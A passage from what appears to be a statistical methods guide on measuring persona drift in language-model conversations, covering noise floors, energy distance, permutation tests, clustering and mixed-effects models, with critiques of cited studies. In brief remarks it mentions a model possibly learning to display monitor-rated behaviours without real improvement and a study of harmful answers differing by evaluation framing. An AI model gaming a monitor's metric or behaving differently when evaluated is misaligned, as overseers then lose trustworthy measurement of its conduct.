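Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, give the same value for the normal distribution. They treat the average distance between two draws as a measure of spread, like the standard deviation. So if a model hasn't changed, a distance score measures only how noisy its answers are.

In the invented study, σ is 0.5, so two answers to the same probe differ by 0.56 points on average. Means of five answers have a standard deviation of 0.22 and a floor of 0.25, which happens to equal the drop the team wants to explain. With 2,000 probes instead of 20, the average absolute change would still be 0.25 even without drift, but its standard error would be much smaller, so a test of whether it exceeds zero would report drift almost every time.

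The formula can overstate the floor for whole-number ratings. If a model answers 3 95 percent of the time and 4 otherwise, its standard deviation is 0.22 and the formula gives a floor of 0.25. But only 9.5 percent of pairs of its answers differ, each by one point, so the true floor is about 0.10. A team with several resamples can skip the formula and average the distances between them.

Divergences also average above zero without drift, by an amount that depends on the number of answers. Suppose a model chooses between A and B with equal probability, and the team asks five times at turn 0 and five times at turn 50. Without any drift, the share of A will differ between the two turns by 25 percentage points on average.

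### Sums, maxima and noisier late answers

When a score sums several distances, its floor is the sum of their floors. SocCogEval's score adds the absolute changes in five traits, so its floor is five times the average floor for a single trait.

Taking the largest distance in a conversation also raises the score expected without drift, because noise is more likely to produce a large value at one of several checkpoints than at a single one. Suppose the team reports, for each probe, the largest distance from turn 0 at any of the five later checkpoints. If each score is the mean of five answers, this maximum averages 0.46 points without drift, compared with 0.25 at a single checkpoint. If each score is a single answer, the maximum averages 1.03, so a typical probe would seem to move by a full point at some stage of the conversation.

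The distance between early and late answers can also grow because the late answers have become noisier. If the standard deviation of one answer doubles from 0.5 at turn 0 to 1.0 at turn 50, the expected distance is 0.80 × √(0.25 + 1) = 0.89, even if the average rating stays the same. A team that measured the floor only at turn 0 would subtract 0.56 and report a drift of 0.33 points.

### One stored answer as the reference

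The drift score in the dialogue simulator *SPASM* is a raw distance between embeddings:

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(e(0), e(t))

where e(0) is the embedding of the answer before the conversation and e(t) is that of the answer at turn t. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so an identical answer scores zero.

The probes run at temperature zero, but the added context can still change which of two almost equally likely openings the model produces, even when both mean the same thing. The justification for the metric assumes that paraphrases have approximately the same embedding. Any difference between their embeddings counts as drift, and the formula does not subtract it.

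Texts from one persona can lie well apart in embedding space. When the researchers embedded the client's side of whole conversations, each persona's embeddings lay on average 0.08 to 0.34 from their centre, depending on which models were talking. Those conversations ran at a temperature of 0.7 and differed in content, so these figures can't serve as a no-drift baseline for the probe answers. But they show that a cosine distance of 0.1 or 0.2 need not mean the persona has changed.

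SPASM's main comparison is less exposed to this problem because it measures the difference between two conditions. In one, the client receives the conversation history with the usual role labels. In the other, the software relabels each line from the client's point of view, as its own words or its partner's. Across three models and three questions, relabelling lowered the drift score by 0.006 to 0.042, and eight of the nine reductions were significant. If noise adds the same amount to the score in both conditions, that amount cancels in the subtraction. It would not cancel if relabelling also made the answers less variable, because less variable answers are closer together, which lowers the score even without a change in drift.

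A drift curve that compares every answer with one stored first answer starts at exactly zero, because at turn 0 it compares that answer with itself. At the next checkpoint the curve jumps to the noise floor, even without drift. On a graph, this looks like sudden early drift followed by a plateau.

All later points also share the error in the first answer. In the invented study, with five answers at each checkpoint, the errors in any two points on a probe's curve of signed changes have a correlation of 0.5, so five high points in a row may all come from the same error. Averaging over turns does not remove this shared error, and neither does taking the area under the curve, which SPASM uses to summarise a conversation.

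It is therefore better to draw more answers at turn 0 than at any later checkpoint. Five answers at each of six checkpoints make 30 per probe. Drawing ten at turn 0 and four at each of the others keeps the same total but lowers the variance of a signed change from 0.10 to 0.0875 and the correlation between points from 0.5 to 0.29. The distances among the turn-0 answers also show how high the curve should start when there is no drift.

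### Signed and squared changes

If the score has a direction that matters, such as more or less agreeable, the simplest correction is to keep the sign of each change. The team averages these changes over probes and conversations and takes an absolute value only at the end, if at all. Without drift, the expected average is zero.

A serious weakness of signed changes is that opposite movements cancel. If ten probes rise by 0.25 points and ten fall by 0.25, the average change is zero even though every answer has shifted.

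Subtracting the floor from the average absolute change does not solve this, because noise and drift don't simply add. With means of five answers, a real change of 0.25 on every probe raises the average absolute change from 0.25 to only 0.33. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.08, a third of the true value. Squares do add:

average squared change = true squared change + s²(early)/K + s²(late)/K

Here s² is the variance of one answer at each checkpoint, and K is the number of answers. In the example, the average squared change is 0.1625. Subtracting 0.05 for each of the two checkpoints leaves 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25, the correct value. The formula subtracts the noise at both checkpoints, so noisier answers late in the context do not inflate the score.

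The corrected square is sometimes negative by chance. Negative values must be kept until after averaging, because replacing them with zero would again push the average above zero when there is no drift.

The corrected score still includes the variation between conversations, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the invented study. Even if the changes averaged zero over all conversations, the mean score of a typical conversation would move 0.24 points up or down. To test whether emotional conversations move a persona further than neutral ones, the team has to compute the same distance for the neutral conversations and subtract it.

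### Distances between and within checkpoints

Free-text answers have no obvious direction, so a signed score is usually impossible. The correction instead compares the distance between answers from the two checkpoints with the distances between answers within each checkpoint.

1. Draw K answers to a probe at the early checkpoint and K at the late one, and embed them all.
2. Average the distances over all pairs of one early and one late answer. With K = 5 there are 25 such pairs.
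3. Average the distances among the early answers (10 pairs) and, separately, among the late answers (another 10).
4. Subtract the mean of the two within-checkpoint averages from the between-checkpoint average.

The table shows the expected results for single ratings on a numerical scale, starting from a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Situation | Between | Within early | Within late | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
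| Nothing changes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| The average moves by 0.5 points | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| The standard deviation doubles | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.05 |

The raw distance is larger when the answers only become noisier than when their average moves by half a point. After the correction, the half-point move has the larger score. The correction also changes the scale, so a corrected score of 0.14 does not mean that the average moved by 0.14 points.

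Which changes the corrected score picks up depends on the type of distance used. SPASM's appendix shows that cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1, so the corrected cosine score is half the squared distance between the two average embeddings. This score responds to a shift in the average answer but barely to a change in spread. The ordinary straight-line distance, without the square, responds to both.

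### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Twice the corrected score, computed with straight-line distances, is a standard statistic. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, review the family of methods to which it belongs. The squared energy distance between two distributions is

D² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are independent early answers, Y and Y′ are independent late answers, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two embeddings. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, provided that their average distances are finite.

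The estimate has to leave out the zero distance between each answer and itself. Stone (2026) leaves these zeros out in *PTED*, a software package for this test, and accepts that the result can then be negative. Including them would shrink the within-checkpoint averages, so D² would average above zero even in an unchanged model. With five ratings per checkpoint and a standard deviation of 0.5, that average would be 0.23.

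Maximum mean discrepancy, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a test, works with similarities instead. A function called a kernel, k, gives a high value to similar answers. The unbiased estimate, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) also sets out, is

MMD² = average k(early, early′) + average k(late, late′) − 2 × average k(early, late)

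again without comparing an answer with itself. If the kernel is minus the distance, this is the energy distance exactly, as Stone notes. Many researchers use a bell-shaped kernel, which needs a width. The usual choice is the median distance between all the answers, but Stone calls this a convention rather than an optimal setting. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied such kernel tests to language models, to check whether a commercial service was really supplying the model it advertised.

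Neither statistic has a natural scale, so a value of 0.05 means little by itself. A permutation test supplies the comparison:

1. Compute the statistic with the true labels, early and late.
2. Pool the answers to each probe, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat this N times, for example 9,999.
4. Add one to the number of shuffled values that are at least as large as the original, and divide by N + 1. The result is the p-value.

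If the labels make no difference, the true labeling is equivalent to a random shuffle, so the permutation test gives a p-value below .05 at most 5 percent of the time. The test doesn't require a formula for the score expected without drift, because the shuffled scores contain the same noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies this test to a plain average of absolute differences, which would be unusable as a raw score. For a claim that goes beyond one frozen transcript, the team has to permute whole conversations instead of single answers.

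This test cannot give a significant result from a single stored first answer unless there are many later answers to compare it with. Stone shows that with one answer in one group and n in the other, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), however extreme the single answer is. With five later answers, the minimum for one probe is therefore .17. If each group has five answers, there are 252 ways to divide them, and the minimum drops to .008.

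In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) computed the energy distance for each of many prompts and added the results. Every hour, their program sampled 800 short answers from a model they hosted. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed copy of the model at the next check. It also detected a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, but only after 18 checks. Researchers studying personas should expect the same, since the test looks for any difference between the two sets of answers, not specifically a change in character.

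Some kinds of change are easier to detect with tests other than the energy distance. In simulations with samples of 30 and 42 values, *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) compared the energy distance with a test built from the mean, variance and two measures of shape. The energy distance was better at detecting a difference in means, but the other test was better in all the other cases tried, including changes in spread. A team that expects a persona to become less consistent should therefore also compare the variances directly.

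With enough answers, any of these tests will detect differences too small to matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The model answered yes 87.0 percent of the time to one wording and 94.8 percent of the time to a nearly identical one. With 168,700 answers to each, the p-value was practically zero. They therefore collect answers to a set of equivalent wordings, find the one whose rate of yes answers is closest to that of the new question, and report a difference only if the gap between those two rates exceeds a threshold. In a drift study, answers at turn 50 would count as changed only if they fell outside the range that harmless rewordings produce at turn 0. This makes the test less sensitive, because each extra wording is another chance for a close match.

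### Dividing by the noise distribution

A third way to handle the floor is to express a distance in units of the noise. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether stored details about a user change a model's reasoning on questions where those details are irrelevant. A labelling model assigned each reasoning step to a value category, such as harm prevention. The researchers then scored the distance, from 0 to 1, between this sequence of categories and the sequence for the same question without user details.

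To measure the noise, they put meaningless text before the question: filler words, blank space or punctuation. The standardised score is

d = (mean distance with user details − mean distance with meaningless text) / standard deviation with meaningless text

If meaningless text gives distances with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a remark about the user's age gives a mean of 0.27, the score is (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.10 = 0.7. For the confidence interval, Fang and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times and recalculated the noise mean and standard deviation each time, because an interval that treats these estimates as exact will be too narrow.

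They also checked that the measure responds more to meaningful details about the user than to meaningless text. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaningless text raised the distance by 11.3 percent over the level with no added text, which was not significant. Mentions of a major life event, such as a bereavement or a serious illness, raised it by 77.8 percent. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the increases were 2.0 and 23.2 percent. Ordinary user details, such as occupation or disability, gave distances significantly above the noise in all four models tested.

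Because this score divides by the noise, the same change looks larger in a steadier model, so the results should also include the raw distances. The formula subtracts only the baseline's noise, so the score would also rise if user details made the reasoning more varied without shifting it in a consistent direction, as in the last row of the table above. Sampling repeated answers with the same user details would distinguish added variation from a consistent shift. Fang and colleagues tested only single questions. For a long conversation, the counterpart of the meaningless text would be filler or a neutral dialogue of equal length.

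### A simulated reference for changes between releases

Sometimes only the totals are still available, not the individual answers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had only totals when they compared successive releases of open models in *The Moving Target*. They ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three releases from each of four model lines, with 200 questions per test and three prompt templates. The average absolute change across the 40 comparisons of neighbouring releases was 8.00 percentage points.

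To find out how much of this change could come from noise, they simulated releases that do not differ. For each line, test and template, they pooled the correct answers of all three releases into one rate, drew new scores for every release from that rate, and recalculated the average absolute change. The simulated change averaged 2.22 points over 5,000 repetitions and exceeded 3.30 in only one repetition in a thousand. The formula for the floor gives nearly the same figure, 2.26 points, which is 1.13 times the standard deviation of 2.0 points for a score of 60 percent on 200 questions, averaged over three independent templates.

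Fan and colleagues use a second simulation only to check their calculations. It drew each release's scores from that release's own observed rate and gave an average absolute change of 8.32 points. This simulation keeps the observed differences between releases, so its result can't serve as the noise floor. Using it that way would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the observed change of 8.00 points was all noise. If one release scores 50 percent and the next 60, the pooled simulation uses 55 percent for both, while the second simulation uses 50 and 60 and adds fresh noise. Its result will therefore be close to the observed value whether or not the releases differ, and usually a little above it, because the added noise widens the differences. It is easy to make the same mistake in a drift study by resampling the early and late answers separately and treating the result as a null distribution.

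Fan and colleagues report that the observed change is 3.60 times the pooled reference, but they decline to calculate a p-value from it because their simulation wrongly treats all the scores as independent. Every release answered the same 200 questions, which makes the real differences less noisy than the simulated ones. The three templates also share those questions and the same model, so averaging over the templates removes less noise than the simulation assumes. These two errors have opposite effects, and the researchers could not determine which was larger without the answers to individual questions.

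The main finding probably holds despite this. Even if the three templates were perfectly correlated and averaging over them removed no noise, the reference would rise by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points, still less than half of 8.00. The confidence interval, from 7.57 to 9.12, is less reliable. Both changes in a line use the middle release, so if that release scores three points too high by chance, the first change comes out three points too high and the second three points too low. Fan and colleagues calculated the interval without accounting for this dependence, and they warn that it is probably too narrow.

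## Fitting a model to repeated measurements

Answers from one conversation share a history. If the user becomes irritable at turn 15, every probe at turn 20 and every resample of it follows that exchange. The independent unit is therefore usually the conversation run.

### Counting conversations instead of answers

For the drop of 0.25 points in the invented study, the standard error is 0.020 if all answers count as independent and 0.089 if each conversation counts once. The t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is about −12 in the first case. In the second it is about −2.8, with a p-value of about .02. Counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is a mistake that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication.

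Survey researchers measure the damage with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, such as a conversation, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of observations by DEFF gives the number of independent observations that would provide the same precision. In the invented study, each conversation has five resamples of the change. The variance is 0.09 between conversations and 0.025 from sampling, so ρ is 0.78 and DEFF is 4.1. The 60 resamples therefore provide about as much precision as 15 independent ones. A weak correlation also matters when clusters are large. With ρ = 0.13 and the eight copies per run that Zheng and colleagues used, DEFF is 1.9.

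Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a conversation. If the team generated its 12 conversations from only four user scripts, conversations with the same script would resemble one another, and the script would be the safer unit. *DecisionTraceBench* (2026), a test of how well systems track information in spoken conversations, groups its 25 recordings into 16 dialogue families because some recordings are two versions of the same dialogue. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one set of 195 prompt identifiers contains only 75 distinct prompts when paraphrases are counted as one. If the claim is about language models in general, the unit is the model, no matter how many conversations each model has.

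Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how much this matters in practice, using 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chat services. The data contain 11,639 pairs of messages and replies, with 66 measures computed on them. The correlation between neighbouring turns ranged from .06 to .93, depending on the measure. It was highest for running totals, since each total contains the previous one. For a series of n turns with a correlation ρ between neighbours, the effective number of observations is roughly

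n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With 200 turns and ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 22. A correlation of .15 between a measure and a label then has a p-value of .51, instead of the .034 you get by treating all 200 turns as independent.

Across the whole dataset, 81 associations were significant when turns were treated as independent, and 34 of them (42 percent) were no longer significant after correction by conversation. Schessl also tested earlier findings on 50 held-out conversations. Of the associations that had passed the correction, 57 percent replicated, compared with 30 percent of those that had failed it. Findings that pass the correction are therefore more dependable, but a finding that fails it isn't necessarily false. The correction may also be too lenient here, because only five people wrote the user messages and one person's conversations probably resemble each other. Schessl surveyed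 about 30 recent papers with turn-level statistics and found that 26 made no correction.

### Comparing whole conversations with a control

Suppose the team also runs 12 control conversations on a neutral topic, and their mean score falls by 0.05. The difference in change is −0.20. Its standard error is √(0.089² + 0.089²) = 0.126, which gives a t-value of about −1.6, a p-value of about .13 and a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.46 to +0.06. The scores in the studied conversations fell, but there is only weak evidence that they fell further than in the controls.

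Pairing can make the comparison more precise, but only if the paired conversations have something in common. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) runs each configuration on the same scripts and random seeds and analyses the differences within each script. If the changes in paired conversations had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the invented study would fall from 0.126 to 0.089, and the p-value would fall to just under .05.

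The exact permutation test that Zheng and colleagues used avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but having few runs limits how small the p-value can be. Six runs can be assigned to studied and control groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three studied runs changed more than all three controls, swapping the two groups would give an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so at least two of the 20 assignments are as extreme as the observed one. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.10, however strong the drift. With four runs in each group, the minimum is 2/70 ≈ 0.029.

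Reporting this limit next to the result helps readers. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) treats each of 15 models as one observation and, alongside its results, reports a smallest attainable p-value of .0022 for a comparison with 455 possible splits and .018 for one with 56.

For paired conversations, the test flips the sign of each pair's difference, which gives 2ᴷ patterns for K pairs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is .063 with five pairs and .031 with six. *DecisionTraceBench* gives all recordings in a dialogue family the same sign, so its 16 families yield 65,536 patterns.

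A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any statistic:

1. Draw 12 conversations at random from the 12 available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers from each conversation drawn, and compute the drift score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

Resampling single answers rather than whole conversations would hide the dependence between answers from the same conversation. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), intervals from resampling whole clusters were about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated every dialogue as independent.

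With few conversations, even the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. For the drop of 0.25 in the invented study, it gives about −0.42 to −0.08, while the usual t-interval runs from −0.45 to −0.05. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the bootstrap interval would contain the true value in only about 91 percent of studies. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in simulations with 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, where nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 90 percent of the time. Cluster-robust standard errors, a common alternative in regression software, need about 50 clusters, according to the econometricians cited in *GYROval*. With 12 conversations, the team should use a t-test or an exact permutation test on one change per conversation.

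### A model with time, condition and their interaction

One change per conversation ignores the checkpoints in between and the differences between probes. A mixed-effects model uses all the answers. It combines fixed effects, which are averages over all conversations, with random effects, which describe how single conversations and probes depart from those averages. For an answer to probe p in conversation c, the model is

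score = β₀ + β₁·time + β₂·condition + β₃·(time × condition)
 + u₀(c) + u₁(c)·time
 + v₀(p) + v₁(p)·time + v₂(p)·(time × condition) + noise

Time runs from 0 at turn 0 to 1 at turn 50. Condition is 1 for the studied conversations and 0 for the controls.

| Term | Meaning | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Average change in the control conversations | −0.05 |
| β₂ | Difference between the conditions at turn 0 | about 0 |
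| β₃ | Additional change in the studied conversations | −0.20 |
| u₀(c) | How far conversation c starts above or below average | not estimated so far |
| u₁(c) | How much more or less than average conversation c changes | standard deviation 0.3 |
| v₀(p), v₁(p), v₂(p) | How probe p differs in level, in change over time and in response to the condition | depends on the probes |

To test for drift, the team tests β₃, the interaction between time and condition. The total change in the studied conversations, β₁ + β₃ = −0.25, also includes β₁, the change expected in any conversation of that length. The probe effects are crossed with the conversation effects because every conversation receives every probe. If the conclusion concerns only these 20 probes, the team can replace v₁ and v₂ with fixed effects.

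Researchers often fit a separate model for each condition and compare the p-values. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* did this for scripted and unscripted conversations. Self-reported symptoms rose by 0.14 points per checkpoint in scripted conversations (p = .001) and by 0.03 in unscripted ones (p = .366). The difference between these two slopes is only borderline significant, even though one p-value is far below .05 and the other far above it. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.06 and a p-value of about .05. The evidence for a difference is much stronger in the observer ratings, which fell by 1.13 points per checkpoint in unscripted conversations and by 0.02 in scripted ones, a difference of about 16 standard errors. The researchers acknowledge that their separate models do not test either difference directly.

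Those models also lack random slopes, the u₁ terms that let each conversation change at its own rate. According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, leaving out slopes that vary produces too many false positives. The size of the error depends on how many answers share a slope. In the invented study, a model with only a random intercept for each conversation would give the average change a standard error of 0.021, hardly better than ignoring conversations. The educational simulation has one score at each of three checkpoints, so its standard errors can be too small by at most a factor of √2. An error that large would not cast doubt on the result for observer ratings, but it would weaken the already doubtful difference in self-reports.

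Even random slopes are not enough when each checkpoint has many answers. If a conversation strays from its own straight line at turn 30, all 100 answers there shift together, but the model would treat the shifts as independent noise. The team can add another random effect for each combination of conversation and checkpoint, or fit the model to the average score for each combination.

### Ratings and yes-no answers

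A linear model treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and it can predict an impossible rating of 5.3. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression instead. For repeated measurements, this means a cumulative link mixed model, which assumes a continuous tendency behind each rating and estimates the thresholds between neighbouring categories:

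P(rating ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(η − θ(j)))

Here η is the right-hand side of the mixed model without the noise term, and θ(j) is the threshold between ratings j and j + 1. The drift test is still a test of β₃.

Linear and ordinal models usually agree when few answers lie at either end of the scale. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, fitted both kinds of model. Up to 37 percent of one set of its ratings were at the maximum. Fitting both models is an easy check for a drift study too.

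For yes-no answers, a logistic mixed model describes the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). This choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. If the share of in-character answers falls from 98 to 90 percent in one condition and from 60 to 52 percent in the other, both drop by 8 percentage points, but the log-odds change by −1.69 in the first and −0.33 in the second. A team should decide in advance which scale its claim refers to.

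*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, uses ordinal models for its ratings and a logistic model for its yes-no outcome. It tests whether the effect of users' growing distress depends on delusional framing, an interaction that suits the question. But its models have only random intercepts for conversations and personas, so they may overstate the precision of estimated changes within a conversation.

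*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies models that give in to pressure from users. Adding the interaction between pressure and turn setting clearly improved its logistic model (χ² = 53.5 with 4 degrees of freedom), so the paper compares the kinds of pressure separately within each turn setting. An average over both settings would have hidden how the effect of pressure differed between them.

These models are less reliable when the answers being studied are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items to test whether harmful answers depended on how a prompt was framed. The standard p-value for one interaction was .025, but a cluster bootstrap gave .18. The estimate had the same sign in 99.5 percent of the resamples, although in a few of them the harmful answers barely varied, which made the standard error unstable. The researchers kept .025 as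 their main result. A drift study with rare refusals can easily produce a similar conflict, so the team should choose its test before seeing both p-values.

### Correlated checkpoints, missing answers and singular fits

A random intercept and slope give each conversation its own straight line, but real conversations deviate from it. A tense stretch between turns 18 and 33, for example, would affect the checkpoints at both turn 20 and turn 30. An autoregressive model accounts for this by giving neighbouring checkpoints a correlation of ρ, checkpoints two apart ρ², and so on. It needs a fairly long series, because with only three checkpoints it is hard to distinguish from a random slope. The simplest safeguard is to compute one slope per conversation and test those slopes, since their spread already reflects any correlation within a conversation.

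Schessl recommends analysing the change from one turn to the next, which lowered the correlation between neighbouring values from .93 to .12 for one running total. This method works well for sudden events but poorly for slow drift. A drop of 0.25 spread evenly over five intervals is 0.05 per interval, but each interval's change has as much sampling noise as the whole change from start to end.

A mixed-effects model can use conversations with missing checkpoints. Its estimates remain valid if whether a checkpoint is missing depends only on observed data, such as the condition or earlier scores. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* lost 1.2 percent of its conversations and some single checkpoints to connection failures and unreadable output. Such failures are probably unrelated to the persona. Refusals are more likely to bias the estimates, because a model may refuse in just the cases where its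 answer would have been unusual.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a study of a therapy chatbot, modelled the pattern of missing assessments together with the users' symptoms and compared several assumptions about why data were missing. A drift study can start by bounding how much missing answers could change the result. If 5 percent of the answers at turn 50 are missing and the rest average 3.0 on a five-point scale, replacing the missing ones with all 1s or all 5s would lower or raise the average by 0.1. A measured change of −0.25 could then have been anywhere from −0.35 to −0.15 with no answers missing.

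Software often warns of a singular fit, meaning it has estimated a random effect's variance as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. The data then contain too little information for all the random effects in the model. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* handled this by removing the correlations between random effects first, then the slopes for interactions, and then the slopes with the smallest variance. *ManyBabies 3*, an infant study across many laboratories, set the order of removal in advance, with the theoretically central slopes last.

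That second principle suits drift studies better. With 12 conversations, the estimated slope variance may be near zero by chance, and dropping the random slope for that reason would make the drift result look far more certain than it is. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) chooses its random effects by comparing model fits, but with only 12 conversations this method can also miss real variation in slopes. A team that cannot fit a random slope should go back to analyzing one change per conversation.

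### Choosing the shape of the trajectory

The model above assumes that the score changes by the same amount in every interval. If the invented team's score instead fell by 0.25 points before turn 10 and then stayed level, a straight line fitted to the six checkpoints would show a gradual decline of 0.18 points. Extended to turn 100, the line would predict a score 0.48 points below the start, almost twice the real drop.

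| Shape | Time terms | Drift test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | t | Difference in slope | Hides early drops and plateaus |
| Piecewise | t and max(t − t₀, 0) | Difference in slope before or after the bend at t₀ | A bend chosen by looking at the results |
| Levelling off | 1 − exp(−t/τ) | Difference in the final change | The final level is a guess if the data end too early |
| Per checkpoint | A separate mean for each checkpoint | Difference in change at each later checkpoint | Less precision and several tests to correct for |

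The piecewise term max(t − t₀, 0) is zero until t₀ and then grows, so its coefficient is the change in slope at t₀. *Nonlinear trajectories of lung function recovery in patients with pulmonary disease* (2026) uses this term with t₀ at day 30 and allows the slopes before and after it to differ between treatments. In the levelling-off curve, τ sets how quickly the score approaches its final value. With few checkpoints and many conversations, fitting a separate mean for each checkpoint is the safest choice, and a team can name one comparison, such as the last checkpoint against the first, as its main test.

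Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each tested model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules about tone, length and format, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated but did not grow steadily in either task. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent.

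To explain this, Dongre and colleagues propose that a large divergence tends to pull itself back towards an equilibrium. They tested the idea by regressing each change on the current level:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

A negative b would indicate a restoring force, and the equilibrium would be −a/b. All six estimates of b were negative, from −0.96 to −2.44.

This regression gives a negative b even when there is no restoring force. If every D(t) is independent noise around a fixed average, an unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one. Because D(t) appears on both sides of the equation, with a minus sign on the left, b is then −1 and the regression explains half the variance. The baseline results for GPT-4.1 (b = −0.96, with 49 percent of the variance explained) and Llama 3.1 70B (−1.05 and 49 percent) are almost exactly what pure noise would give. One estimate, b = −2.44,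 contradicts the theory, because each deviation from the equilibrium would turn into one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction and the process would never settle.

The data do support the weaker conclusion that the divergence did not rise steadily in these short conversations. But much of the divergence is probably a permanent difference between the two models, present from the first turn. A fairer test of a restoring force would use separate resamples for the two sides of the equation, so that they share no sampling noise. A team that only wants to know whether drift has stopped can estimate the slope over the last few checkpoints and report its confidence interval.

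### The experiment of Leins and colleagues

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) carried out most of the steps in this section on a large scale. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of attention deficit disorder who tells a friend about the school day. Each model completed 25 runs for every combination of six conditions and two symptom levels, for a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each.

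After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest segment without seeing the persona's instructions. They scored 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. Their averaged scores were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation of .973. This means the averages contain little random scoring error, but it does not show that human raters would agree with them.

In the control condition, the model received no reminders of its persona. In two fixed-schedule conditions, it got either the full persona text or a short reminder after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. In three adaptive conditions, it got the full text, the short reminder or a newly written instruction about specific behaviours whenever its score had moved too far from its checkpoint 1 value.

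The control group's average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 points. The published change of −21.0 is a median, so it does not equal the difference between these averages. To find the shape of the decline, the researchers fitted five curves to the control data and compared them by AIC and BIC. Both values fall as the fit improves and rise with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
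|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 8893.0 | 8924.4 |
| Quadratic | 7 | 8773.4 | 8810.1 |
| Logarithmic | 6 | 8723.9 | 8755.3 |
| Separate mean per checkpoint | 11 | 8711.2 | 8768.8 |
| Piecewise, bend at checkpoint 2 | 7 | 8705.8 | 8742.5 |

The piecewise curve was the best model on both criteria and fitted far better than a straight line (χ² = 189.2 with 1 degree of freedom). Using a separate mean for each of the seven checkpoints hardly improved the fit (the published values imply χ² = 2.6 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = .62). The researchers also had a reason independent of the scores for where they placed the bend, since the first scheduled prompts could affect only checkpoint 3 and later. They did not test a curve that levels off completely.

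After the bend, the control score fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint, or about 12 points in all, so roughly 8 of the 20 points it lost came between checkpoints 1 and 2. The main test compared each condition's slope after the bend with the control slope, using a random intercept and slope for each conversation.

| Condition | Slope after the bend | Difference from control (95% interval) | Fall in the average, first to last checkpoint |
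|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −2.39 | – | 19.9 |
| Scheduled full persona | −1.56 | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.09) | 13.1 |
| Scheduled short reminder | −1.86 | 0.53 (0.27 to 0.79) | 16.0 |
| Adaptive full persona | −1.47 | 0.92 (0.66 to 1.18) | 13.3 |
| Adaptive short reminder | −1.74 | 0.65 (0.39 to 0.91) | 16.0 |
| Adaptive specific instruction | −0.32 | 2.07 (1.81 to 2.33) | 7.7 |

All five differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Specific instructions reduced the rate of decline after the bend by 87 percent. Over the whole conversation, they reduced the fall in the average by 61 percent, from 19.9 points to 7.7. The monitor that wrote these instructions received scores on the same 18 symptoms that served as the outcome, so the model may have learned to display the rated behaviours without portraying the persona more faithfully.

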